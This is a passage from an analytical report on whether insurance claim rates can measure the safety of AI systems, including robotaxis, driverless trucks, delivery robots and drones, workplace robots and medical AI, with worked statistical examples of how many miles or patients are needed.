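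Lemonade may avoid this mistake, since it uses detailed driving data to set its prices. If its FSD customers' premiums cover all of their claims, including those from manual driving, that would be useful evidence that the discount fits the risk. To show that the software caused the savings, Lemonade would also have to rule out that careful drivers were more likely to buy the policy.

### How much a premium reveals

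A premium has to cover expected claims, the insurer's expenses and its profit. The expected cost of claims is their frequency multiplied by their average cost, so a premium can fall because the insurer expects fewer claims, cheaper claims or both. It can also fall because the insurer accepts less profit.

Suppose an insurer charges 8 cents for a manual mile, of which 6 cents cover expected claims and 2 cents cover expenses and profit. It cuts the price of an automated mile to 4 cents. The same cut is compatible with very different beliefs:

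| Expected claims cost per automated mile | Reduction in claims cost | Left for expenses and profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 67% | 2 cents |
| 3 cents | 50% | 1 cent |
| 4.2 cents | 30% | A loss of 0.2 cents before expenses |

An insurer might offer a discount for driver assistance to attract customers. EMARKETER's *Lemonade's Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance* describes Lemonade's policy as a way to win wealthy electric-car owners and establish itself as an insurer for automated vehicles. That gives Lemonade a reason to offer the discount before it has much evidence of its own, though it doesn't show that the company disbelieves Tesla's figures.

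Mispricing a small insurance program also costs an insurer little. If Lemonade had 5,000 FSD customers and undercharged each by $500 a year, it would lose $2.5 million a year, less than 0.2% of the $1.55 billion of premiums it had in force in the third quarter of 2026. A large insurer offering the same discount to millions of drivers would risk much more, so its price would be better evidence of what it believed.

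High premiums are equally hard to interpret. Insurance averages $3,159 a year for electric cars and $2,218 for gasoline cars, a difference EMARKETER attributes largely to repairs and battery replacement. A Tesla could therefore crash less often than another car and still cost more to insure. Claim frequency is a much better measure of safety than the price of the policy.

Regulation can also prevent insurers from setting prices that reflect what they believe about risk. In July 2026, California's legislature was considering a bill that would let insurers offer discounts for good driving recorded by telematics (Insurance Journal, *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature*, 2026). Where the law doesn't allow a discount, we can't infer from its absence whether insurers think the driving is safer.

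A premium is most informative when an insurer has a lot of its own claims, sells many policies at that price and keeps the price after seeing the resulting claims. An insurer without a long record has to give its own claims a low credibility weight and rely on other evidence. In Lemonade's case, that evidence came from Tesla, which makes the software. The price cut shows that Lemonade was willing to risk some money on Tesla's figures. It will be stronger evidence if Lemonade still offers the discount after several years of claims.

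### The claims data insurers want

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), which represents insurers owned by their policyholders, is more cautious than Lemonade. In July 2026, it held that insurers still needed credible data on claim frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before they could price automated miles differently from human-driven ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

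This request is reasonable for private cars and covers most of what HLDI's studies lack. To calculate claim frequency, an insurer needs to know how many miles the system drove and which claims arose from those miles. To determine what caused a crash, it needs records of whether the person or the software was in control and what each did beforehand. Severity and repair costs matter because a system that prevents crashes can still be expensive to insure if its sensors break in the crashes that still happen.

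Automakers hold much of this information. NAMIC has asked for access to standardized vehicle data since at least 2018, according to CollisionWeek's *Mutual Insurers Association Optimistic about Automated Vehicles* (2018). Announcing its 2025 report on the technology, NAMIC (2025) said no clear legal framework determines who owns crash data from automated vehicles or who can see it. NAMIC told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that automated vehicles need "proper validation of safety and data".

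Another trade association, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA, 2026), wants insurers to be able to identify a car's driving systems and software. It also wants consistent names for these systems, and for owners to be able to authorize the sharing of their data. Without the software version, an insurer would record a car as the same model before and after an update that changed how it drives.

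Insurers would benefit commercially from this access, but they do lack evidence. NAMIC's position is harder to defend for Waymo, because insurers already have good evidence of how often its cars lead to claims. They have much less public evidence of what Waymo's claims and repairs cost.

Insurers also have to produce some of the missing evidence, by recording automated miles separately and publishing the claims. Lemonade is in a good position to do this. If 5,000 customers each drove 6,000 miles a year with FSD, they would cover 30 million miles. At 3 property-damage claims per million miles, manual driving would produce about 90 claims over that distance. If FSD produced half as many, the 95% range around its 45 claims would be 33 to 60, well below 90. A year of data from a few thousand customers could therefore show whether FSD miles have fewer claims, though not whether the software is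 the reason.

Lemonade could avoid the bias from drivers choosing where to use FSD by counting all the claims for each car, as HLDI does, and comparing Teslas whose owners use FSD with similar Teslas whose owners don't. Using FSD mainly on easy roads doesn't by itself change a car's total. In the earlier example, software with no effect would leave the total at 2.5 claims per million miles, while software that halved claims on the miles it drove would lower it to 2.1, a reduction of 16%. With a large comparison group and 3 claims per 100 vehicle years, a study would need about 10,000 insured vehicle years of FSD users to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. HLDI's first BMW study had twelve times that many for partial automation. HLDI, which Lemonade and NAMIC both help fund, already has the methods to run such a study.

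## What must hold for claims to measure other AI systems?

Driving is unusually easy to judge by insurance claims. The victim of a crash normally knows at once what hit them, most motorists carry insurance, and miles driven can be counted the same way for people and machines. Other AI systems lack some of these advantages. The table lists eight conditions that made it possible to compare Waymo with human drivers.

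| Condition | In the Waymo comparison | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm has an identifiable victim | A dented car has an owner | Nobody claims, so real harm leaves no record |
| The victim notices soon | People usually notice a crash at once | Recent years look safe because their claims have yet to arrive |
| The victim can trace the harm to the system | The car is at the scene and its cameras record the crash | The victim blames someone else or gives up |
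| Most people who do the task carry liability insurance | Nearly every state requires it | The human benchmark describes an unusual minority |
| Someone can count the exposure | Waymo logs its miles, and Swiss Re can estimate other people's | A number of claims can't become a rate |
| People do the same task under the same liability rules | Motorists use the same cities' streets and answer to the same courts | Claim rates differ because the work or the law differs |
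| Claims are frequent enough | Human drivers have about 3 property-damage claims per million miles | Luck hides even a large difference |
| The system stays the same long enough | Waymo's software changes, but its crash results have held up | The claims describe a system that nobody uses any more |

These conditions don't have to hold perfectly, as long as they fail about equally for people and machines. If victims can identify a careless courier but not a careless robot, the robot will look safer than it is.

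The closest cases to robotaxis are other machines that move around people:

| Machine | Main insurance for harm to people | Unit of exposure | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck | Commercial auto liability | Miles | Liability claims against human-driven trucks |
| Sidewalk delivery robot | The operator's general liability | Deliveries or miles | Couriers in cars, on bikes or on foot |
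| Delivery drone | Aviation liability | Deliveries or flight miles | The same couriers |
| Warehouse or humanoid robot | Workers' compensation, general and product liability | Hours worked or packages handled | Workers' compensation claims where people do the work |

Nobody seems to have published a claim rate for any of these machines in 2025 or 2026, so the practical question is whether someone could calculate one.

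### Driverless trucks

Trucks come closest to meeting all eight conditions. Some states set high insurance minimums. Alabama, for example, requires $1 million of cover per accident for driverless vehicles in commercial use, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026). Insurance is also available. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Bot Auto Insurance Model Making Autonomous Truck Risk Measurable, Not Theoretical* describes a package of liability, cargo and other cover for Bot Auto, which hauls freight between Houston and San Antonio. The announcement shows that an insurer accepted the risk at some price, but it would be much stronger evidence about safety if it included that price and the claims.

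The human benchmark is harder to build for trucks than for cars, because large trucking companies pay many losses themselves. *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), from ATRI, the trucking industry's research institute, reports that large fleets self-insure more than small ones. A benchmark based only on insurers' files could miss many of large fleets' smaller claims, so researchers would need the companies' own loss records too.

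The cost of truck claims is a particularly bad guide to safety. Among companies that ATRI (2026) surveyed, liability losses per mile rose by an average of 33.1% from 2021 to 2024, while the crash rate for heavy trucks fell 2.6% across the industry. ATRI blames litigation for much of the increase. FreightWaves' *ATRI documents big jump in insurance premiums* reports the same pattern over a longer period. From 2017 to 2025, the cost of truck insurance rose an average of 8.3% a year, while the rate of crashes that injured or killed someone fell 8.4% over the whole period.

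Liability claims leave out truckers' own injuries, just as they leave out car drivers' own injuries. Workers' compensation normally covers the truckers. Deloitte estimates that workers' compensation insurers could lose about $3 billion in premiums if driverless trucks replace 380,000 long-haul drivers. Some of those premiums now pay for injuries that would no longer happen.

Kodiak, another driverless truck company, has used a quicker test. Nauto, which sells driver-monitoring systems, put its equipment in Kodiak's trucks and gave them the top safety score among more than 1,000 commercial fleets, according to Fox News' *AI truck system matches top human drivers*. A score like this needs far fewer miles than a claims study because risky driving is much more common than crashes. But it predicts harm only if fleets with better scores have fewer claims. A score designed to catch human failings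 such as distraction may also miss mistakes that only software makes.

### How many truck miles would be enough?

ATRI gives insurance costs in cents per mile, not claims per mile, so this example assumes that human truckers have 1 injury claim per million miles, close to Swiss Re's 1.04 for car drivers. The true rate for long-haul trucks may be lower because they spend most of their time on highways.

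Suppose a driverless fleet has half the injury claim rate of human truckers. Over 26 million miles, human truckers would average 26 claims and the fleet would average 13. To show that it is safer, the fleet needs a count whose 95% Poisson range lies entirely below 26. The highest such count is 16, which has a range of 9.1 to 25.98. A fleet that averages 13 claims has about an 84% chance of having 16 or fewer, and therefore of showing that it is safer.

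For other cases, a reasonable approximation is

Miles needed = [(1.96 + 0.84 × √(1 − d)) / d]² / human claim rate

where d is the true reduction, 1.96 comes from the 95% range and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of success. For a halving, d is 0.5 and the squared part is 26.

| Human injury claims per million miles | Miles to detect a halving | Miles to detect a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 million | 61 million |
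| 1 | 26 million | 184 million |
| 0.3 | 87 million | 613 million |

The average truck in ATRI's data covered 85,991 miles in 2025, so one truck would take about 300 years to drive 26 million miles. Aurora's trucks, which run in Texas and beyond, had driven 250,000 miles without a driver by January 2026, and the company reported no collisions, according to Carrier Management (2026). At the assumed rate, human truckers would have a 78% chance of no injury claims over that distance, so Aurora's record is a good start but very weak evidence about injuries.

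This could change quickly. Aurora expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. If 200 trucks each drove as far as the average human-driven one, they would cover 26 million miles in 18 months. Driverless trucks don't need rest breaks, so they might cover that distance in half the time, although the last claims would arrive later.

These figures are for a human benchmark large enough that chance hardly affects it. A trucking company might prefer to compare driverless trucks with its own human-driven ones on the same routes, which would make the miles much more comparable. It would then need about 45 to 50 million miles of each kind of driving, because chance would affect both claim counts.

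### Delivery robots and drones

Sidewalk robots are already common enough to study. Serve Robotics, one of the larger operators, had about 2,050 of them in 44 US cities early in 2026 (Kataria, 2026, *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*). But claims can measure their safety only if the people they injure file them. After a robot from another operator, Starship, knocked over a pedestrian, an employee told police he wanted to offer her the company's insurance information and "promo codes", according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robots*. If a victim accepts the codes instead of filing a claim, the injury won't appear in insurance data.

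A victim who wants to claim may struggle to prove what happened. Nguoi Viet's *Being hit by a 'robot car', claiming insurance is not easy* (2020) describes an accident in Frisco, Texas, in which a Starship robot scuffed a car's bumper. Starship allegedly refused to release its footage. Recordings make claims a better measure of responsibility only if both sides can see them.

The robots also change quickly. In March 2026, a Serve robot smashed a glass bus shelter in Chicago after all three of its sensor systems failed to detect the wall. Serve then changed how its robots operate near shelters and updated their software and hardware, according to AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics Delivery Robot Reportedly Crashed into Chicago Bus Shelter*. These changes make the robots' earlier record less useful for predicting future shelter crashes.

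A robot from a rival, Coco Robotics, also broke a Chicago bus shelter. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that Coco told a local station this was its first collision with such a structure in more than 1 million miles of deliveries. One such collision in 1 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per million miles.

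These robots should be compared with people per delivery rather than per mile, because a robot and a courier may travel very different distances to deliver the same meal. A courier who drives 4 miles per delivery and has Swiss Re's average of 3.08 property-damage claims per million miles would have about 12 claims per million deliveries. A robot that travels 1 mile per delivery and has 6 claims per million miles would have about twice as many claims per mile as the courier, but only half as many per delivery. Its claims should also be less serious, since Coco's robots travel at no more than about 5 mph. If the robot replaces a courier on a bike, who may have no liability insurance, claims provide no usable human benchmark.

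Drones have the same problem, and their operators report different units. *Alphabet's Wing to Start Drone Delivery in San Francisco Bay Area* (Rooprai, 2026) reports that Wing, a drone company owned by Alphabet, had completed more than 750,000 deliveries by March 2026. At the invented courier's rate, people delivering by car would have had about nine property-damage claims over that many deliveries. By the same calculation as for trucks, Wing would need about 2.1 million deliveries to show that it had halved the rate.

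Zipline, a drone delivery company, counts flight miles instead. *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives its record as 140 million miles with "zero incidents". If that means no liability claims, the record is extremely good, since car drivers would have had about 430 property-damage claims over the same distance. But the page also mentions a backup flight computer that recently saved a delivery in midair, so "incident" evidently doesn't include every malfunction. Many of the miles may also have been over places with little to hit.

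A study of paid claims on general liability policies can miss drone injuries because these policies may exclude aircraft. Verisk's *The Future of Drones Is Up in the Air* describes a wedding photographer whose drone hit a guest in the face, costing the guest the sight in one eye. The photographer's general liability policy excluded aircraft, so the insurer refused to pay, and the court agreed. Commercial delivery companies can buy aviation cover instead. *Drone Delivery Insurance*, a sales page from the broker BWI Aviation Insurance, puts the price at $2,000 to more than $10,000 a year per drone. A researcher can't tell from a per-drone price how far each drone flies.

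### Robots at work

When a robot injures an employee in the US, workers' compensation usually pays regardless of fault, which makes its claims a promising source of evidence. But the claim record must include the fact that a robot was involved. IMA's *Emerging Liability Exposures in Advanced Manufacturing*, a broker's guide, reports that information on nonfatal robot injuries was sparse before a 2015 federal reporting rule.

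The choice of exposure can reverse the result here too. In an invented warehouse, 200 people handle 10 million packages a year and have 10 injury claims. Robots then take over half of the work:

| | Before robots | After robots |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 200 | 100 |
| Injury claims | 10 | 6 |
| Claims per 100 workers | 5 | 6 |
| Claims per million packages | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The remaining workers face a 20% higher risk, but there are 40% fewer injuries per package moved. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Industrial robotics and workplace safety* warns of higher rates of serious injury as robots share more space with workers. Those rates could rise even where total injuries are falling.

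One injury can produce several claims. After workers' compensation pays, a product liability claim against the robot's manufacturer may follow. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* adds that the software developer and the company operating the machine can also face claims. Researchers should therefore count injured people rather than claims. The article also notes that the same robot can pose different risks in two warehouses because the layout and the way people work around it differ. A fair study would compare robots with people in the same building, or across many buildings with similar work.

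Insurance for humanoid robots is too new to provide a claims record. Tokio Marine, a Japanese insurer, planned to start selling robot cover in November 2026 at about 20% more than conventional industrial insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). The policy also pays for repairs and replacement workers' wages, and an insurer with little data may charge more for uncertainty, so the higher price doesn't mean Tokio Marine expects robots to hurt 20% more people. The Chinese insurer CPIC sells humanoid cover by the day, week or month, which at least records how long each robot was insured.

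Home robots will be harder to judge from claims. *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux announced in October 2026 what they call Britain's first household policy for humanoid robots. The person a home robot is most likely to hurt is its owner or a relative, who may have nobody to claim against except the manufacturer. There is also no obvious human benchmark, because people rarely insure themselves against minor injuries they cause themselves at home.

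### When the liability rules change

A change in the law can make a machine appear to become safer or more dangerous, even if it meets every other condition. A human driver is normally liable for negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would. Product liability instead depends on whether the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous, and strict product liability doesn't require anyone to have been careless.

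Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues (2023), in *Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving*, give a formula that shows where the law enters:

Injury claims = (miles driven / miles per collision) × share of collisions with some liability × share of liability claims involving injury

Only miles per collision measures how often the machine crashes. The law affects the share of collisions that involve some liability. Suppose the driverless truck fleet from the earlier example has one collision every 100,000 miles, or 260 over 26 million miles, and a quarter of its liability claims involve an injury. The liability shares below are invented.

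| Liability rule | Share of collisions with some liability | Injury claims | Compared with 26 for human truckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as for a human driver | 20% | 13 | 50% fewer |
| The company pays whenever its truck helped cause the crash, careless or not | 40% | 26 | No difference |
| The victim must prove that the truck was defective | 10% | 6.5 | 75% fewer |

The trucks drive identically in all three rows. A rule that makes the company pay without proof of carelessness adds claims that would have failed before. A rule that requires proof of a defect can reduce the number of claims, because showing that software is defective may require an expensive expert, and few people would hire one for minor damage such as a dented door.

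Claims can also move out of car and truck insurance if product liability replaces driver liability. Researchers would then have to count claims under both kinds of policy, which is easier when one insurer provides both. Allianz Partners will provide both for Waymo's launches in London and Munich, according to PYMNTS.

Otuteye and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that negligence rules will carry over to driverless vehicles, with product liability adding a small chance of very expensive claims. Claims would then remain largely comparable with those for human drivers. Some legal scholars want a bigger change. According to Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose charging manufacturers fees, eventually based on how often their vehicles crash, to reimburse the insurers that pay claims. Kyle Logue would extend a similar approach to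 all transportation accidents. Logue's version would be better for measuring safety because people and machines would face the same rule, whereas a rule for automated vehicles alone would make their claims no longer comparable with those for human drivers.

Researchers could correct for much of that break if they planned for it. For a year or two after a change in the law, adjusters could judge a sample of collisions under both the old rule and the new one. If the new rule doubled the share of collisions that led to payment, researchers could halve the later claim counts before comparing them with human claims from the old system.

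## Could malpractice claims judge medical AI?

Medicine is the best place outside transport to try the method, because doctors usually carry liability insurance and insurers have decades of claims against them. Researchers have also tested how well those claims reflect harm by checking patients' records for negligent injuries and counting how many led to a claim. Very few did, and most claims came from patients whose records showed no negligence. If medical AI halved negligent harm, claims might not show the improvement until the AI had treated hundreds of thousands of patients.

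### What reviewers found in patients' records

The best-known test is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which drew a random sample of 31,429 patients from New York hospitals in 1984. Reviewers searched the records for injuries caused by medical care rather than illness, and judged which were due to negligence. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the records with malpractice claims from across the state. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed claims. Weighted to represent the whole state, the share who filed was 1.53% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

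Reviewers found no injury from medical care in 26 of the sample's 51 claims and evidence of malpractice in only nine, according to *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique by the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company.

*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) did the same with 14,700 hospital records from 1992. Nurses screened the records, and doctors judged the cases the nurses flagged.

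| What reviewers found | Patients | Patients who claimed | Share who claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent injury | 161 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Injury without negligence | 426 | 4 | 0.9% |
| No injury from medical care | 14,113 | 10 | 0.07% |

In this sample, patients with a negligent injury were about 26 times as likely to claim as other patients, but there were so many other patients that they made 14 of the 18 claims. Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, compare this to screening for a rare disease, where most positive results are false even with a good test because so few people are ill. They conclude that a typical hospital could greatly reduce negligent injuries without much reducing its claims.

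With only eighteen claims, the 95% range for the share without negligence is wide, from 56% to 92%. The reviewers could also have been wrong, or missed harm that nobody recorded. But Studdert and colleagues cite a ten-year follow-up of the Harvard study, in which the reviewers' judgments closely matched those of insurers' experts in all but three of 46 litigated cases. The larger weakness is that both studies describe hospital care from more than 30 years ago, and the share of injured patients who claim may have changed since.

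### Similar harm, very different claim rates

Studdert and colleagues also compared their results with those from New York and an earlier study in California. The middle row of this table is calculated from their figures.

| | California, 1970s | New York, 1984 | Utah, 1992 | Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent injuries per 1,000 hospital stays | 7.9 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Claims per 1,000 hospital stays | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
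| Claims per 100 doctors per year | 17.4 | 14.0 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

Care in California looks more than twice as dangerous as care in Utah when measured by claims per doctor, but less than half as dangerous when measured by claims per hospital stay. The record reviews found similar rates of negligent injury in both states, so either measure could have misled an analyst who had only the claims.

Claim rates still change over time, partly because so many injured patients never claim. According to *Medical Malpractice*, a set of University of Utah course notes, these unclaimed injuries allow lawyers to bring more or fewer claims as their business and the law change. In late 2025, The Doctors Company's *Industry and Company News* reported that claims against doctors were becoming more frequent for the first time in two decades. In 2026, the company reported that they had become less frequent. If a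 hospital had introduced AI between those two reports, its claims might have fallen for reasons unrelated to the software.

In Candello (2026), a malpractice claims database, the number of surgical cases fell between 2020 and 2025, but a larger share ended in payment and each cost more to resolve. The total number of claims could therefore fall while the number of paid claims rises.

### Claims against the doctor who used the AI

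Most medical AI advises a clinician, who remains responsible. If a radiologist and an AI tool both miss a tumor, the patient will probably claim against the radiologist or the hospital. The insurance broker Burns & Wilcox says AI is "not really changing the exposure", because professionals must check the information whether or not they use AI. The malpractice insurer ProAssurance is less sure, and calls the division of liability between provider and developer contentious.

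An insurer may record only that a diagnosis was missed. Even if the adjuster notes that the radiologist used AI, the claim reflects both the software's mistake and the radiologist's failure to catch it. Claims involving partial automation in cars have the same problem.

Some insurers have started counting these cases. Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* cites insurance industry figures showing that claims involving an AI tool grew by 14% between 2022 and 2024. But hospitals were also using more AI. Burns & Wilcox cites federal data showing that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier, a relative increase of about 8%. Wider use could therefore explain the whole rise in claims. To learn whether AI makes care safer, insurers would need to know how many patients' care involved it, and how often similar patients treated without it filed claims.

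### Slow claims and unlike patients

Malpractice claims also arrive slowly. Patients in Utah and Colorado had two years to sue, and Studdert and colleagues collected claims through 1996 for injuries from 1992. A developer could replace its model many times in those four years.

Patients differ much more than city streets do. The Doctors Company reports that in the Harvard study, the share of patients injured by their care ranged from 1.5% in obstetrics to 16.1% in vascular surgery. The share of injuries due to negligence also depends on the task. Leape (1991) attributes 17% of injuries during surgery to negligence, compared with 75% of injuries from diagnostic mishaps. Diagnostic AI should therefore be compared with doctors who make the same diagnoses in similarly ill patients, not with doctors in general.

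The patients also differ in how likely they are to claim. In Colorado, people who had a negligent injury and didn't claim averaged 60 years old, while claimants averaged 41. Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, covered 58% of the first group and 16% of the second. Studdert and colleagues suggest that lawyers are partly responsible, since they usually take a share of the payout, which is smaller for people with little income to lose.

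Malpractice claims could make AI look safer than it is if it mainly treats people who can't easily see a doctor, because those people may also be less likely to claim. Suppose AI and human doctors harm patients equally often, but 1% of the AI's injured patients claim, compared with 2% of the doctors'. The AI would then have half as many claims per patient.

### The insured AI that renews prescriptions

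The clearest case of insurance for medical AI meant to work without a clinician is in Utah. Since January 2026, residents have been able to request a $4 prescription renewal from Doctronic's AI system, which covers about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy covering its AI, which the company says holds the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor. Company officials said this coverage is explicit, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). Such a policy could keep doctors from absorbing the claims, because an insurer could record them against the software itself.

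The separation isn't complete, though. Utah waived some licensing rules for the pilot in an agreement signed in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The agreement preserves patients' right to seek compensation from Doctronic but also allows a doctor to be the named prescriber without any contact with the patient, so an injured patient might claim against both the company and the doctor.

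The agreement introduces autonomy in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors approve renewals before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review renewals after they go to the pharmacy. From then on, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic describes the 250- and 1,000-patient limits as applying separately to each group of medicines, which would make the first two phases longer.

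Doctors were still reviewing every refill in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board had asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, partly because a doctor was approving each renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Any claim from those months would therefore reflect a doctor's decision as well as the AI's.

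Nobody seems to have reported a malpractice claim over a Doctronic renewal, but this is very weak evidence of safety. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to data cited by Nonalgorithmic. If a doctor handles 3,000 visits a year and Utah's 1992 claim rate still applies, doctors face about 24 claims per million visits. They would average about 0.05 claims over 2,317 visits, and a service ten times as dangerous would probably still have none.

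Doctronic also says there have been no adverse events. This is more informative, but even if the AI had completed 600 renewals without harming anyone, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1 in 200. And the agreement only requires Doctronic to report the adverse outcomes it learns of.

The AI probably completed some of the simplest requests, because it passes complicated ones to doctors. In an invented example, an AI completes the simplest quarter of renewals and harms 1 patient in 1,000, while doctors handle the rest and harm 5 in 1,000. The AI looks five times as safe, even if the doctors would have done just as well with the simple renewals. A fair study would compare the whole service, AI and doctors together, which harms 4 in 1,000, with a clinic that receives the same mix of requests.

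### What Doctronic's agreement rates measure

For now, the doctors' reviews are much more useful than claims. Doctronic and news reports have given three rates of agreement between the AI and doctors, which measure different things:

- The 99.2% figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone visits and covers treatment plans, not prescription renewals.
- The 91% figure comes from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.
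- The 97% figure is Doctronic's more recent public claim about agreement with human doctors.

The 91% figure is the most relevant to safety because it covers the renewals that could harm someone if no doctor intervened. It also means doctors disagreed with about one recommendation in 11. Most of those disagreements may not matter much: in an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

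The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the independent review that Utah has started is important. Ideally, the doctors in that review would judge each request without seeing the AI's answer, since a reviewer who sees a plausible recommendation may accept it too quickly.

Utah is already extending the approach to decisions with more scope for error. In October 2026 it added three pilots, including one for first acne prescriptions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that these too could eventually run without human review.

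### How many patients would show a halving of harm?

If human doctors negligently harm 1 patient in 100 and 2% of those patients claim, then out of 10,000 patients, 100 are harmed and two of them claim. Utah and Colorado had 3.5 claims without negligence for each claim with it. At that ratio, another seven patients claim, making nine in all.

An AI that halves negligent harm prevents only one of those nine claims, or 11%, assuming the seven patients who weren't harmed by negligence still claim.

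The formula used for driverless trucks gives the number of patients needed when the human rate is already well known. If researchers instead compare two groups of equal size, one treated by AI and one by doctors, each group needs about

Patients per group = 7.84 × (h + a) / (h − a)²

where h and a are the rates per patient for humans and AI. The table gives the numbers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

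| What researchers count | Human rate per 10,000 patients | AI rate per 10,000 patients | AI patients needed, human rate known | Patients needed in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent injuries, by record review | 100 | 50 | 2,600 | 4,700 |
| Claims, if only negligent injuries led to them | 2 | 1 | 130,000 | 235,000 |
| All claims | 9 | 8 | 680,000 | 1.3 million |

Reviewing patients' records requires less than 1% as many patients as counting all claims, and it would still require far fewer if the reviewers made a fair number of errors. If they wrongly found negligent harm in an extra 50 of every 10,000 patients in both groups, each group would need about 7,800 patients instead of 4,700.

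Counting only paid claims, as Swiss Re and Waymo did, would help if insurers paid mainly for negligent injuries. According to the American Medical Association (2026), 72% of malpractice claims closed between 2016 and 2018 ended without payment. If those included every claim without negligence, the number of patients needed would fall toward 130,000. But if payment had nothing to do with negligence, dropping 72% of the claims would only discard data, and the number needed would rise to 2.4 million. The Doctors Company points out that the Harvard researchers found no relation between negligence and a claim's outcome. As an insurer that defends doctors, the company has an interest in that conclusion, so it would be worth testing on recent claims.

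At about 3,100 requests a year, Doctronic would need 220 years to reach 680,000 patients and ten months to reach 2,600, even if each request came from a different person. Harm from renewing a familiar medicine is probably much rarer than 1 in 100, which would raise both patient numbers.

A randomized trial would also account for differences between patients. If chance decides whether the AI or a doctor handles each request, the two groups should be about equally ill and equally inclined to sue. Researchers could then count serious medication errors, hospital admissions and deaths without waiting for patients to file claims.

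### When claims would add something

Claims are more useful for finding harms that the company and its reviewers missed. Doctronic's list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the AI renews one for a patient who should have stopped taking it, and the patient has a serious bleed two months later, a hospital would treat the bleed and Doctronic might never hear of it. The renewal could look reasonable to a doctor who reads only the chat. A claim would connect the bleed to the renewal, and one such case could reveal a fault that affects many other patients.

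Severe injuries are also somewhat more likely to lead to claims. Studdert and colleagues estimated that 3.8% of negligent injuries causing significant or major disability led to claims, compared with 2.5% of all negligent injuries. Most severe harm still leads to no claim, so an absence of claims would not be reassuring.

Old claims could help test diagnostic AI before anyone relies on it. Candello (2025) identified over 12,000 malpractice cases related to diagnosis. Where the original scans and notes survive, researchers could give them to an AI and see how often it catches what the doctor missed. They would have to include ordinary cases too, to measure false alarms, because an AI that flagged every patient for cancer would catch every missed tumor.

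A national database of malpractice payments made on behalf of doctors could provide part of a human benchmark for autonomous systems. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes a study that used the database to examine payments involving radiologists from 1990 to 2024. Researchers would still need to know how many scans the radiologists read. If the database records only payments made on behalf of doctors, they would also need to find payments for AI elsewhere.

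If an AI system treated 5 million patients, then under the assumptions above, human doctors would have 4,500 claims and the AI 4,000, a difference far too large to be chance. But the same gap would appear if the AI were no safer than the doctors and its patients were just 11% less likely to claim.

Utah could find out how many injuries never lead to a claim by repeating the 1992 study on patients whose prescriptions an AI renewed. Doctronic must give the state a final report on harm to users, complaints and legal action within 30 days of the agreement's end. The agreement ran for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more, so the report might not be due until November 2027. If independent doctors also reviewed a random sample of the patients' later medical records, the state could estimate how many injuries had led to a claim and how many Doctronic had never heard about.

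## Could claims judge chatbots and software agents?

Insurers already use claims to judge software. Cyber insurance covers a company's losses from hacking, fraud and data leaks, and at least one insurer publishes claim rates for the security products its customers use. Insurers could probably judge a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, in the same way if it did routine work that people carry insurance for, such as bookkeeping. Claims would be a poor way to judge companion chatbots. Even many years without a claim would be weak evidence about the risk of a fault that affects thousands of customers at once.

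### Claim rates for security products

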